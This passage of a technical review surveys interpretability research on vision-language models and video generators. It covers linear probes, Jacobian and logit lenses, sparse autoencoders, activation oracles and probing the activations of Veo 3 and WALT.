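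The strongest result concerns emotion in speech. Billa played Ultravox recordings of actors speaking in one of six emotional tones and asked it to name the emotion. Ultravox was right 17.3% of the time, about chance, and mostly answered "neutral". A linear probe on its last layer was right 55.7% of the time. Billa then trained the language model with LoRA on labelled recordings, leaving the encoder and projector unchanged. On new recordings, the written answers were right 61.8% of the time and the probe 63.2%, so the gap shrank from 38 points to about 1.

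LoRA training hardly changed the accuracy of probes for the speaker or the words. The model's answers about emotion improved by 44.5 points, but the emotion probe improved by only 7.5, so the training mostly taught the model to report information it already encoded. Part of the improvement in answers may come from the model no longer defaulting to "neutral". Billa writes that training on a text objective doesn't have this effect, but reports a comparison only between the original model and the one trained on emotion.

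This supports the idea that training determines which information a language model can report. It is weaker evidence that distance from text makes information hard to report, because labelled examples could also fix many other faults. For images, Billa acknowledges that the effect is partial and expects it to be stronger for properties such as texture, depth and material, which the experiments didn't cover. All five models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

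### Other explanations

Some information may be lost before it reaches the language model. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, compared each image's nearest neighbours before and after the projector. In LLaVA and Idefics2, another open VLM, about half of the neighbours changed, and in Qwen2.5-VL almost 90% did. They then searched for photographs of the same bird species and checked whether one was among the five most similar images:

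| Model | Before the projector (%) | After the projector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 21.8 | 17.2 |
| Idefics2 | 30.8 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.7 | 26.4 |

Qwen2.5-VL's projector changed the neighbours most but made the search more than twice as accurate, so a change of neighbours isn't necessarily a loss.

Li and colleagues also trained networks to reconstruct the encoder's patch vectors from the projector's output. LLaVA answered less accurately when the patches that contained the answer were hard to reconstruct. In one photograph, it misread the fifth number, and the patches showing that number were among the ten reconstructed least accurately. The projector may lose fine details like this even when a probe can still name the main object. But Li and colleagues note that the poor reconstructions could be due to the reconstruction network.

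Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, attribute the problem to differences between images and text that larger models won't remove. Suppose the vectors $v_i$ represent concepts in an image encoder and $w_i$ the same concepts in a language model. A linear map from the first to the second exists only if

$$\sum_i a_i v_i = 0 \quad \text{implies} \quad \sum_i a_i w_i = 0$$

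for all numbers $a_i$. If the image vector for "zebra" is the sum of those for "horse" and "stripes", the same must hold for the word vectors.

Gideoni and colleagues tested this with analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Text encoders ranked the right concept in the top ten more than 75% of the time, and image encoders less than 45%. The researchers conclude that no linear map can exist. But a projector has to map images to words, and this test would rule out a linear map in that direction only if a relation held for images but not for words. They mostly found the reverse, which counts against a linear map from words to images.

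Their training experiment is more convincing. They built a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B with an encoder trained only to classify images, and removed a few concepts, such as pizza and umbrellas, from the paired images and texts. The encoder could recognise these objects and the language model knew the words, but the VLM named them in only 21.5% of test pictures, compared with 87.3% when trained on the full data. The language model therefore needed paired examples to connect most of these features to words. Similarly, the models that couldn't match squiggles did better after learning names for them.

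Gideoni and colleagues also trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different encoders. Versions whose image features were organised more like the language model's did better on four tests of common VLM failures, including counting the legs of altered animals. This similarity was almost uncorrelated with performance on two reasoning tests. The researchers caution that they haven't shown that making the features more similar would fix the failures.

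A model may also be able to use the visual information but give more weight to what it expects from text. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) calls this language bias. The results on blue bananas fit this explanation better than the explanation that the decoder can't read the image, because the models' answers depended on the pictured colour.

Pang and colleagues offer a narrower explanation for failures in counting. They divide the task into picking out the objects, representing how many there are and linking that quantity to a number word, and they attribute the failure to the last step. Garcia's text-only models also failed to report counts that probes could read, and a mismatch between images and text can't have caused those errors.

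## Translating activations into words to study hallucinated objects

A trained probe can find only the properties that someone has labelled. Other methods translate activations into words without such labels, which makes them useful for studying hallucination, where a model reports an object that isn't in the picture.

In July 2026, a researcher showed LLaVA-1.5-7B 39 photographs without a lamp and asked whether each contained one. The model answered yes every time, as it also did when a lamp was there, so its answers didn't indicate whether a lamp was present. The researcher then applied a Jacobian lens, which ranks words by how strongly an activation promotes them, to the visual tokens. Out of 32,000 words, the median rank was 16 for objects in the picture, 111 for the absent lamp, and 430 for absent objects that the question didn't mention.

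On average, the activations distinguished present objects from absent ones, though medians don't show how often the lens would be right about a single picture. The question came before the image, so the word "lamp" could influence the visual tokens, which may be why the lamp ranked above other absent objects. The logit lens separated the objects similarly, with ranks of about 11, 282 and 3,142, so the result doesn't depend on the newer method.

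Changing the question was enough to elicit the information. When asked whether the picture showed, for example, a lamp or a dog, LLaVA chose correctly in 77 of 78 trials, counting "Dalmatian" as a dog. A large constant offset towards "yes" could explain this, because it would cancel out in a choice between two objects. It could also explain why LLaVA's preference for "yes" over "no" developed almost identically across the layers for present and absent objects. Zhou found a similar offset towards "hazard" in questions about excavators.

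Choosing between two objects is an easier test, however, because one of them is always in the picture. It doesn't show that LLaVA could recognise a picture containing neither. The experiment was also small, with one older model, 13 object categories and 39 main images.

### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the lens and tested it on Anthropic's Claude models. It has three steps:

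1. Take the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Calculate how a tiny change to it would change the last layer's activations at the same position and at every later one. Each result is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian.
2. Average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 varied prompts to get one matrix per layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

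3. To read a new activation, multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's output layer:

$$\text{JLens}(h) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\right).$$

Averaging the Jacobian across prompts matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt also reflects how the model uses the activation in that particular prompt. The average shows which words the activation tends to make more likely, immediately or later in the text.

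The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. It assumes that a direction means the same thing in an early layer as in the last one. Suppose an early layer encodes "dog" as $h = (1, 0)$, while the output layer's row for "dog" is $(0, 1)$. The logit lens then gives "dog" a score of 0. If the later layers add the first number to the second, then

$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_\ell h = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},$$

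and the score for "dog", before normalisation, is 1. Garcia's count directions, which were almost at right angles to the rows for the digits, could be misread by the logit lens in the same way.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final predictions, tended to skip intermediate steps of a calculation and show the output instead.

The Jacobian lens also has limits. It applies derivatives to the whole activation, even though derivatives describe the effect of small changes. In its basic form, it can only show concepts that correspond to a single token, so it isn't suited to the nameless shapes and joints that VLMs struggle to match.

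### Swapping one object for another

The lens also gives each word $w$ a direction, $v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w$, where $u_w$ is the output layer's row for that word. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that, to first order, a step in this direction raises the word's average score at least as much as any other step of the same length.

To replace "dog" with "cat", the experimenter puts the two directions in a matrix $V$, reads how much of each the activation contains, and exchanges the two amounts:

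$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + \alpha V(\sigma(c) - c).$$

$V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the activation contains 5 units of "dog" and 1 of "cat", $\alpha = 1$ changes this to 1 and 5, and $\alpha = 1.5$ changes it to −1 and 7.

In LLaVA, an exact exchange produced a tie between the two objects. A full switch needed an $\alpha$ of about 1.25 to 1.5, which pushes the amounts beyond their original values. Swapping two words unrelated to the picture had no effect at the same strength. After the dog-to-cat switch, LLaVA described a Dalmatian as a cat with black and white spots, so the edit changed the animal but not its coat. Other edits were less precise, such as replacing a car with a plane, which also added a sky.

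These edits show that the directions can change what LLaVA describes, but a test on Claude suggests that such directions usually contain only a small part of what a model encodes about a concept. Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into a part made from a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, yet swapping it for another concept's put that concept among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

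The lens therefore finds the part of a representation that most affects what the model can report, so a word's absence from the lens is weak evidence that the information is missing. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude processed a Spanish passage. Claude then named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked.

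In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) extended the lens to the vision encoder by calculating derivatives back through the whole language model and the projector. At first, words such as "photo" and "image" ranked highest for almost every picture. When they subtracted the average activation $\mu$ of a set of ordinary photographs from each activation $h$, the names of the pictured objects ranked much higher.

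They also described each concept with several words. For a Canadian flag, "Canada" ranked first and "Canadian" seventh, while "maple" ranked only 116th but was among the five most useful directions for reconstructing the activation. Replacing one concept's directions with another's redirected answers to multi-step reasoning questions, and the effect generally grew as they used more words. Some of that growth is expected, because the edit copies activations from a run on the other picture, and using more directions copies more of that run, possibly including the answer.

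One of their examples shows that a word can rank high mostly because of the question, which is why a lens needs a blind baseline. For a question about a skateboarding move, the correct word, "grind", ranked ninth when the model had neither the photograph nor a description, and first when it had the photograph.

### Visual tokens that the logit lens misreads

The choice of lens can change the conclusion about where a model recognises an object. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a small projector to connect a frozen vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a frozen language model with 743 billion parameters. For a picture of a dog on grass, they checked whether each visual token favoured "dog" or "grass".

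With the Jacobian lens, "dog" ranked first on the dog's patches from layer 12 of 78. Lee and colleagues conclude that the concept comes from the projector and that the language model only translates it into its own vocabulary. With the logit lens, "dog" didn't rank first until the middle layers, which by itself suggests that the language model identifies the object gradually.

The supporting probe is less specific than this conclusion, because a probe can separate an object from its background without identifying the object as a dog. On the projector's output, it separated the two with a score of 0.96 (chance is 0.5), and no later layer raised the score by more than 0.03.

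The logit lens can also misread a token by predicting what comes next. In an example from *LatentLens*, a patch showed the printed word "couch", and the logit lens gave "es" or "potato", which would continue the text as "couches" or "couch potato". To avoid this, *LatentLens* compares a visual token with the activations that the language model produces for words in nearly three million image captions. The words with the most similar activations become the description, and their captions give them context. For example, a patch of a church tower matched the word "clocks" in a caption about a tower.

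Across 15 VLMs, this method gave interpretable descriptions for 68% of visual tokens, compared with 24% for the logit lens and 32% for comparing tokens with the model's input word vectors. Adding the tuned lens's correction didn't help the logit lens. GPT-5 judged the descriptions and agreed fairly well with human raters. The standard was lenient, though. A token counted as interpretable if any of its five best words matched something in the picture, even outside the token's patch, or was conceptually related to it.

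Similarity can also produce false matches. In three of the VLMs, a few caption words were the nearest match for most visual tokens, whatever the picture showed. Rescaling each dimension of the activations removed these matches. The experiments also didn't test whether the VLMs use the information in these descriptions.

### Turning a question into a readout

The lenses mostly name objects. To read a particular attribute, such as colour, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, approximated how the language model answers one fixed question. For a question such as "Which word best describes the color of this object?", they calculated the average Jacobian $J_q$ from the visual tokens to the activation that produces the answer. The score for word $w$ is then

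$$z_w = u_w^\top J_q(\bar v - \bar v_0),$$

where $\bar v$ is the average of the object's visual tokens and $\bar v_0$ is the same average over the example images. The question thus selects the property, while the Jacobian lens averages over many contexts.

They compared this readout with a linear probe on Qwen3-VL-4B, using 16 example images for each of four possible answers. The accuracies were, in per cent:

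| Property | Trained probe | Readout from the question | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.0 | 72.5 | 90.0 |
| Material | 63.6 | 78.9 | 89.5 |
| Shape | 51.9 | 65.5 | 74.2 |
| Activity | 80.3 | 84.9 | 90.2 |
| Object name | 86.8 | 78.7 | 82.3 |

Only the trained probe needed labels. The example images for the other readout were chosen by label in this test, but random images worked about as well for the first four properties. De Senneville and colleagues suggest that with so few labels, the probe relied on the most prominent information in the activations, the object's identity. This would explain why it did best on names and poorly on colours.

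The model's own answers were more accurate than either readout on everything except names, so asking the model is the better way to learn a colour. The readout from the question is more useful for studying or changing how the model answers. For colours, steering along its directions succeeded 83.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% for a probe trained on 16 times as many images. Because the readout from the question imitates the model's computation, it is less suited to finding information that the model doesn't use.

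### Linear image features and sparse autoencoders

*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) examines how LLaVA-NeXT-7B represents the thousand ImageNet classes. Linear probes on the average of the model's visual tokens identified an image's class about as well as probes on dedicated image encoders. To test whether class directions in the activations affect the output, the researchers averaged the activations separately for pictures of two classes, then steered every visual token along the difference between the averages.

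Steering a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza" made the model describe a picnic. With moderate steering towards "backpack", it described two lions as two people in lion costumes, and with stronger steering, as two people wearing backpacks. The descriptions thus combined the edits with other information in the picture, such as the setting and the number of animals.

Directions taken from text worked no better than random ones. The researchers tried the output layer's rows for the class names, which the logit lens uses, and the activations the names produce as text. The Jacobian lens also starts from the output layer's rows, but it maps them back through the later layers, which may be why its directions worked in LLaVA-1.5. This explanation is untested because these experiments didn't compare the Jacobian lens's directions with the text-derived ones in the same LLaVA model.

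Steering had less effect in later layers, and setting all visual tokens to zero after layer 12 barely affected how coherent the descriptions were. Rajaram and colleagues conclude that the text has taken up the image information by then. The steering result supports this, but the zeroing result is weaker evidence because a coherent description can still be wrong.

To look beyond ImageNet's classes, they trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rebuilds an activation from a few active features:

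$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d,$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term of $\mathcal{L}$ rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most entries of $f$ at zero. Each feature has a strength $f_i$ and a direction, the matching column of $W_d$. The SAEs had about 32,000 features, of which five were active on average.

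Training an SAE needs no labels, but it doesn't name the features either. Human raters looked at images and text that activated a feature to different degrees, described what the images had in common and what the text had in common, and then judged whether the two descriptions matched. One feature responded to boots. Another responded to water, and activating it on all the visual tokens of a picture of a cannon on dry land made the model describe a moat. An SAE can therefore suggest properties that nobody thought to look for, and researchers can use it to induce specific hallucinations.

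The evidence that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) improve on simpler methods is weak. Raters found SAE features only slightly more interpretable than the model's individual neurons. About 20 features could reproduce most of the effect of a steering vector, so one ImageNet class doesn't necessarily correspond to one feature. Replacing the visual tokens with the SAE's reconstructions reduced accuracy on question-answering tests only slightly, but replacing all tokens reduced it almost to chance.

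Saurez and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation on language models by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which SAE features did not consistently outperform simple linear baselines at detecting a known property. Rajaram and colleagues compared their SAEs with neurons and steering vectors, but didn't compare the SAEs' accuracy with that of linear probes on the same pictures. De Senneville and colleagues consider SAEs hard to train reliably and of limited use for steering, though they didn't include any in their own comparisons.

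### Models that answer questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The experimenter inserts the activations at placeholder tokens in the oracle's input and asks a question in ordinary language. During training, the oracle answers questions about the other model's instructions, does yes-or-no classification, and predicts the text before or after an activation.

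In one test, researchers trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They then gave an oracle the model's activations and asked it for the word. Oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such tests, even though they had not been trained on activations from the models used in these tests.

A flexible oracle can also mislead by combining clues into a conclusion that the original model never reached, or by inventing a plausible answer. A linear probe is less able to do this. The oracle experiments used only text, so they don't show how well the method would detect hallucinated objects.

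A VLM is similar to an image oracle, however, since its language model also learns to answer questions about activations from a vision encoder. The point-matching experiments showed that a VLM can fail to report information that a simple comparison recovers. An image oracle might have the same weakness, so its failure to mention an object wouldn't prove that the activations lacked information about it.

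### Probes trained without labels

Another approach trains a probe without labels by relying on logical consistency. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) takes a question such as "Is this claim true?" and gives the model one version ending in "yes" and another ending in "no". After subtracting the average activation for each ending, it trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that minimise

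$$\left(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages setting both to 0.5. A probe for truth can satisfy both terms, but so can other probes. If a probe gives "yes" a probability of 1 for every left-wing claim and 0 for every right-wing one, and does the reverse for "no", its loss is also zero.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that this happens in practice. They gave Llama 3.1 8B political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt was about accuracy, nearly all the methods, including CCS, gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. For online comments, most methods gave answers that matched toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness,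 even when the prompt was about sexual explicitness.

The researchers also added irrelevant cues to solutions to maths problems. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods find whichever feature is most salient to the model. They inferred salience partly from which feature the methods found, so salience isn't yet an independent explanation. The maths experiments are stronger evidence that an irrelevant feature can mislead the probes, because the researchers added that feature themselves.

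These tests used text, but the trained probes on Qwen3-VL-4B seem to have had a similar problem when they relied on the object's identity instead of its colour. A probe trained without labels on questions about lamps could likewise learn to detect indoor scenes. In Canavan and colleagues' tests, combining many unsupervised probes or adding labelled examples from an easier task sometimes helped, but neither worked reliably.

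## Reading meaning from the activations of video generators

A video generator turns text into a clip, so a user can't ask it what an existing video shows. Researchers can instead run the video through the model and read its activations. Because the model learned to remove noise, they also have to decide how much noise to add.

### Using a generator as an encoder

Most current video generators are diffusion models. An autoencoder, a network that compresses a video and can restore it, first turns each training video into a smaller array of numbers, $z_0$. Training then mixes $z_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$, and a second network learns to undo the mixing, usually with a caption as an additional input. To generate a clip, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps.

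The noise level $t$ is how far the mixing has gone, from 0 for the clean video to 1 for pure noise. In Wan 2.2, an open model, the mixture is

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\varepsilon.$$

At 60% noise, an entry of 2 with a noise value of −0.5 becomes 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.5. Models like Google's Veo 3 use $z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$, where a fixed schedule sets $\bar\alpha_t$. The same percentage can therefore mean different amounts of noise in the two models.

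King, Mahendran and colleagues (2026), in *Gen4U*, read the activations in three steps:

1. Compress a real video and add a set amount of noise.
2. Run the network once, with an uninformative text such as "A video of a scene". The real caption would give away the answer. An empty text worked about as well.
3. Take the activations at a chosen layer and train a readout on them, leaving the generator frozen.

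Reading the activations takes one forward pass, while generating a video takes many. The noise level affects what the activations contain. With little noise, the network can restore a patch mostly from the patch itself, but more noise removes fine detail, so the network has to rely on what the whole scene probably contains.

### Depth and objects in image generators

The first evidence came from image generators. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the activations of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, as it produced pictures. At each of 15 denoising steps, the probes predicted which pixels belonged to the main object and how far away each pixel was. Two other vision models supplied the labels from the finished pictures.

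At the last step, the probes on the denoising network scored 0.85 for overlap with the labelled object, where 1 is perfect, compared with at most 0.30 for a copy of the model with random weights. They already scored 0.84 at step 5, when the picture was still very noisy, while a probe on the autoencoder scored only 0.15 at that step.

Chen and colleagues also changed the activations during the first five steps so that the probe placed the object somewhere else, while keeping the prompt and the starting noise the same. The object in the new picture overlapped with the intended position by 0.69, compared with a baseline of 0.46. The generator was therefore using the representation the probe had found.

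In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) marked pairs of regions in real photographs and trained a linear classifier to predict, for example, whether one region was the shadow of the other. On a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100, Stable Diffusion scored 95.4 on shadows, about the same as DINOv2 at 95.8. On whether two surfaces were perpendicular, Stable Diffusion scored 86.0, DINOv2 82.1 and OpenCLIP 71.8. Stable Diffusion and DINOv2 both scored about 84 on whether two regions were made of the same material.

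The best noise level depended on the property. Out of 1,000 steps, step 20 was best for material and step 360 for whether two regions lay on the same plane. Zhan and colleagues chose each level on validation pictures and tested it on others, so the search did not inflate their scores. But their questions were about geometry, light and surfaces, not what the objects were.

### Good geometry and weaker recognition in WALT

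*From Image to Video* (Vélez, Polanía and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of WALT, a video generator introduced in *Photorealistic Video Generation with Diffusion Models* (2023). One was trained to generate videos, and the other had the same design but was trained only on single frames. The researchers froze both models and trained attention-based readouts on their activations. The video version did better on every task, but the margin varied widely. Its score was 68% higher for tracking points through a video and only 1.8% higher for classifying ImageNet pictures.

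They also compared a larger video version, which has 1.9 billion parameters, to dedicated encoders. V-JEPA learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video. Kinetics-400 contains clips of human actions that are often recognisable from a single frame, while Something-Something V2 (SSv2) has classes that depend on motion, such as pouring something and pretending to pour it.

| Task | WALT | DINOv2 | SigLIP | V-JEPA |
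|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (% correct) | 72.8 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 68.8 |
| Kinetics-400 (% correct) | 61.5 | 70.2 | 76.0 | 69.6 |
| SSv2 (% correct) | 59.7 | 50.7 | 44.8 | 68.4 |
| Depth (error) | 0.124 | 0.108 | 0.154 | 0.123 |
| Camera movement (error) | 0.617 | 2.307 | 2.442 | 0.409 |
| Point tracking (score, 1 is best) | 0.735 | 0.526 | 0.396 | 0.737 |

WALT was well behind the two image encoders on ImageNet and Kinetics, but it beat both of them on SSv2, and it beat V-JEPA, a smaller model, on ImageNet. Vélez and colleagues call semantic tasks a core weakness of generative diffusion models in this setting, but WALT was mainly weak at recognising things by their appearance, which image encoders are particularly good at.

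### Comparing neighbours

Another way to look for meaning is to check whether a video model groups clips as a language model groups their captions. This readout needs no training. For each clip, the researcher finds the $k$ clips with the most similar activations in the video model, and the $k$ clips whose captions have the most similar activations in the language model. The alignment score is the average share of neighbours in common:

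$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|\mathcal{N}^{\text{video}}_k(i) \cap \mathcal{N}^{\text{text}}_k(i)|}{k}.$$

For example, four clips might show someone frying an egg, someone stirring pea soup, a tennis match and a football match. With $k = 1$, the two cooking captions are nearest to each other in the language model, and so are the two sports captions. The nearest neighbors in the video model match these for three clips, but the football match is nearest to the soup, perhaps because both are mostly green. The score is therefore 3/4.

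Random neighbours would give an alignment score of about 0.01 in the usual setting of 1,024 clips and $k = 10$. Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Reflections*, got about 0.2 from strong encoders with one caption per clip. Using many frames and ten captions raised the best scores to nearly 0.4 without changing the models, so scores are comparable only when the frames and captions are the same. Among video encoders trained without text, those with higher alignment also tended to be better at classifying actions and estimating depth, but the relationship was weak for point tracking.

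The measure is less informative about the order of events. Zhu and colleagues used captions such as "A red circle appears after a blue circle". The language models usually placed such a caption closest to the one with the colours swapped, which describes the opposite order. A video model that encodes which things appear, but not their order, can therefore still align well with captions.

Zhu and colleagues called the alignment of generative video models with text "quite weak". Together with the WALT results, this suggested that generators learn how scenes look and move but little about what those scenes show.

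### Where meaning peaks in Veo 3 and Wan 2.2

King and colleagues tested whether this still holds for newer generators. They measured alignment at many layers and several noise levels, averaging the activations over each clip. Veo 3 aligned more closely with captions than Wan 2.2 did, and at its best settings much more closely than WALT. In both new models, alignment with text, DINOv2 and VideoMAEv2 (an encoder that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos) was highest at 60% noise.

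The agreement on 60% is only approximate, partly because the percentage doesn't mean the same thing in each case. King and colleagues also list noise levels of only 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% for their other experiments. If they used the same levels here, the real peak could be some way from 60%.

The two models differed more in how alignment varied with depth. Wan's alignment peaked about a quarter of the way through the network, while Veo's peaked early, dipped in the middle and peaked again later. King and colleagues suspect that the middle layers compress the representation, as in some other large transformers, but leave the question open.

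They then trained probes on Veo's activations to classify the actions in SSv2. A linear probe on the average of all patches and frames did best at about 60% noise and 70% of the way through the network. An attention probe did best at about 30% noise and 80% depth. Their explanation is that at lower noise the information is in particular patches. If only one patch in a thousand encodes the apple in someone's hand, averaging shrinks that patch's contribution to a thousandth, while an attention probe can learn to select the patch.

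The attention probe also has more parameters, about 6 million compared with 1 million. King and colleagues argue that this can't be the main reason for its success, because the probe had little advantage at 90% noise in the early and middle layers. But there may be little for any probe to detect at that noise level, so the result doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of selecting patches. A larger nonlinear probe on the averaged activations would test this more directly.

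Both probes did much worse at the last layers, perhaps because these layers prepare the pixel output. Meaning is also spread across layers and noise levels. With only 100 training clips per class, a linear probe on the single best layer and noise level classified 17.0% of clips correctly. Combining 12 layers and four noise levels raised this to 24.9%, but required a separate pass for each noise level. *Characterizing Motion Encoding in Video Diffusion Timesteps* (2025) describes a noise-level boundary between motion and appearance in text-to-video models, so one noise level may not suit both.

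### Actions, captions and geometry

With the full training set, an attention probe on Veo 3 was right on 72.6% of the SSv2 clips:

| Frozen model | SSv2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Veo 3, with augmentation | 72.6 |
| V-JEPA | 72.2 |
| Veo 3, without augmentation | 71.3 |
| 4DS, 21 billion parameters | 68.2 |
| InternVideo2 | 67.7 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 65.6 |
| WALT | 59.7 |

Augmentation here means randomly hiding some frames and patches from the probe during training and softening the labels. King and colleagues describe the result as state of the art, but the lead over V-JEPA is only 0.4 points, and with about 25,000 test clips, each score has a standard error of about 0.3 points. The setup matters more than this sampling error, since a V-JEPA model of about the same size scored 68.4% in Vélez and colleagues' tests. The comparison also leaves out V-JEPA 2, a newer version that the paper cites.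 It is safer to conclude that Veo's features are about as good as those of a strong dedicated encoder on this task.

Veo's 13-point lead over WALT on SSv2 is much clearer. However, SSv2 mostly tests motion, and WALT already beat the image encoders on it. WALT was weak on ImageNet and Kinetics, and King and colleagues don't report results for Veo on either. Captioning comes closer to testing whether Veo has overcome that weakness.

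For captioning, they trained a small adapter to turn the frozen activations into 32 input vectors for Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter language model that they also fine-tuned slightly. The scores below are CIDEr scores, which measure how closely a caption's phrases match those in human captions, with more weight on distinctive phrases. COCO consists of photographs, and VATEX of ten-second YouTube clips.

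| Visual features | SSv2 | COCO | VATEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 204.5 | 118.5 | 66.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 198.6 | 114.2 | 58.4 |
| Veo 3 at 30% noise | 289.5 | 54.9 | 44.8 |
| Veo 3, trained with several noise levels | 280.4 | 69.3 | 56.7 |
| Veo 3, several noise levels and double resolution | – | 102.0 | – |

Veo's large lead on SSv2 is partly due to the models it was compared with. SSv2 captions follow templates such as "A person is putting an apple into a fruit basket", and SigLIP processes each frame separately, so it has no direct access to motion. A video encoder would have been a harder test. On COCO and VATEX, where captions depend more on naming objects and scenes, both versions of SigLIP did better.

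Some of the COCO gap came from the setup rather than missing concepts. Doubling the resolution alone added 32.7 points, probably because many COCO captions mention small objects. Training on copies of each example at several noise levels also helped, since the captioning datasets were small. When King and colleagues kept the language model frozen and trained only the adapter, Veo's best VATEX score fell from 56.7 to 48.5, so most of the caption quality didn't depend on retraining the language model.

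The geometry results are also mixed. For depth in indoor scenes, Veo's average relative error was 0.075, compared with 0.084 for the earlier 4DS encoder. King and colleagues took the 4DS figure from another paper and trained a decoder with 23 million parameters on Veo's activations, so some of the improvement may come from the decoder. For camera movement between the first and last frame, Veo's error was 1.10 and DINOv2's was 1.08. Matching DINOv2 is weak evidence that Veo's activations represent camera movement well. King and colleagues call DINOv2 a strong baseline, but its error was more than five times V-JEPA's in Vélez and colleagues' test on other videos.

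Other properties may be harder to read. *LeanWAM* (2026) cautions that features which help a video model predict the next frames don't necessarily make a robot's actions easy to decode.

### Captions, scale and the choice of settings

King and colleagues write that training purely for video generation at scale is enough to produce general-purpose features. But the generators' training included captions, and a caption helps a model remove noise only if the model connects the words to what is on screen. Learning this connection could account for some of the alignment with text, even though nothing in the training directly rewarded similar neighbours.

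Two earlier results complicate this objection. WALT was also trained with text, yet its alignment was weak, while VideoMAEv2 was trained without any text and aligned with captions better than DINOv2 did. Training on captions is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for good alignment. Veo could still have benefited from better captions, because its developers used Gemini models to write detailed ones. Training the same generator with and without captions would show how much the captions contribute.

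The claim that better generators have richer features is based on a few models that differ in size, data and captions. Vélez and colleagues found partial support for it in WALT. Enlarging the model from 284 million to 1.9 billion parameters raised its accuracy from 61.8% to 72.8% on ImageNet and from 51.0% to 59.7% on SSv2. But over the training of one model, video quality correlated only moderately with accuracy on SSv2 (0.45) and negatively with how well a readout estimated camera movement (−0.55).

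Searching over layers and noise levels also favours the probes. For alignment, King and colleagues report the best pair of layers from the two models. For depth and camera movement, they report the best setting and don't describe a separate set of videos for choosing it. These scores may be slightly too high. But the search can't explain the main pattern, because classification, depth and camera movement all gave their best results 70% to 80% of the way through the network and at 30% to 60% noise.

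*Gen4U* was written entirely by researchers at Google DeepMind, which develops Veo 3. Outsiders can't inspect Veo 3's activations, and the paper doesn't give the model's size. Some of the researchers had earlier published the unfavourable results on WALT, another Google model, so they haven't reported only successes. But *Gen4U* reports the classification, captioning and geometry tests only for Veo. Other groups could repeat those tests on Wan, whose weights are public, though its lower alignment suggests the results would be worse.

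*Gen4U* also leaves open whether Veo uses the decoded information when it generates a video. Chen and colleagues' interventions addressed this question for Stable Diffusion. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) reports that swapping activations in certain middle layers of a video generator strongly changed the outcome. Researchers could test Veo in a similar way by changing its activations along a probe's direction for an action and checking whether the action in the video changes.

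*Gen4U* doesn't measure how probing Veo's activations compares with prompting it, because King and colleagues didn't prompt Veo to do the same tasks. A generator can be prompted to do a task if it can draw its answer. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) uses this approach for images.

### Generators built on readable features

The need to search for a noise level comes partly from the kind of data the generator denoises. Wang, Morano and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Can Guide*, point out that the compressed arrays of ordinary autoencoders are poorly suited to linear readouts. Some newer image generators instead denoise the features of a pretrained encoder such as DINOv2, and a decoder turns the clean features into a picture.

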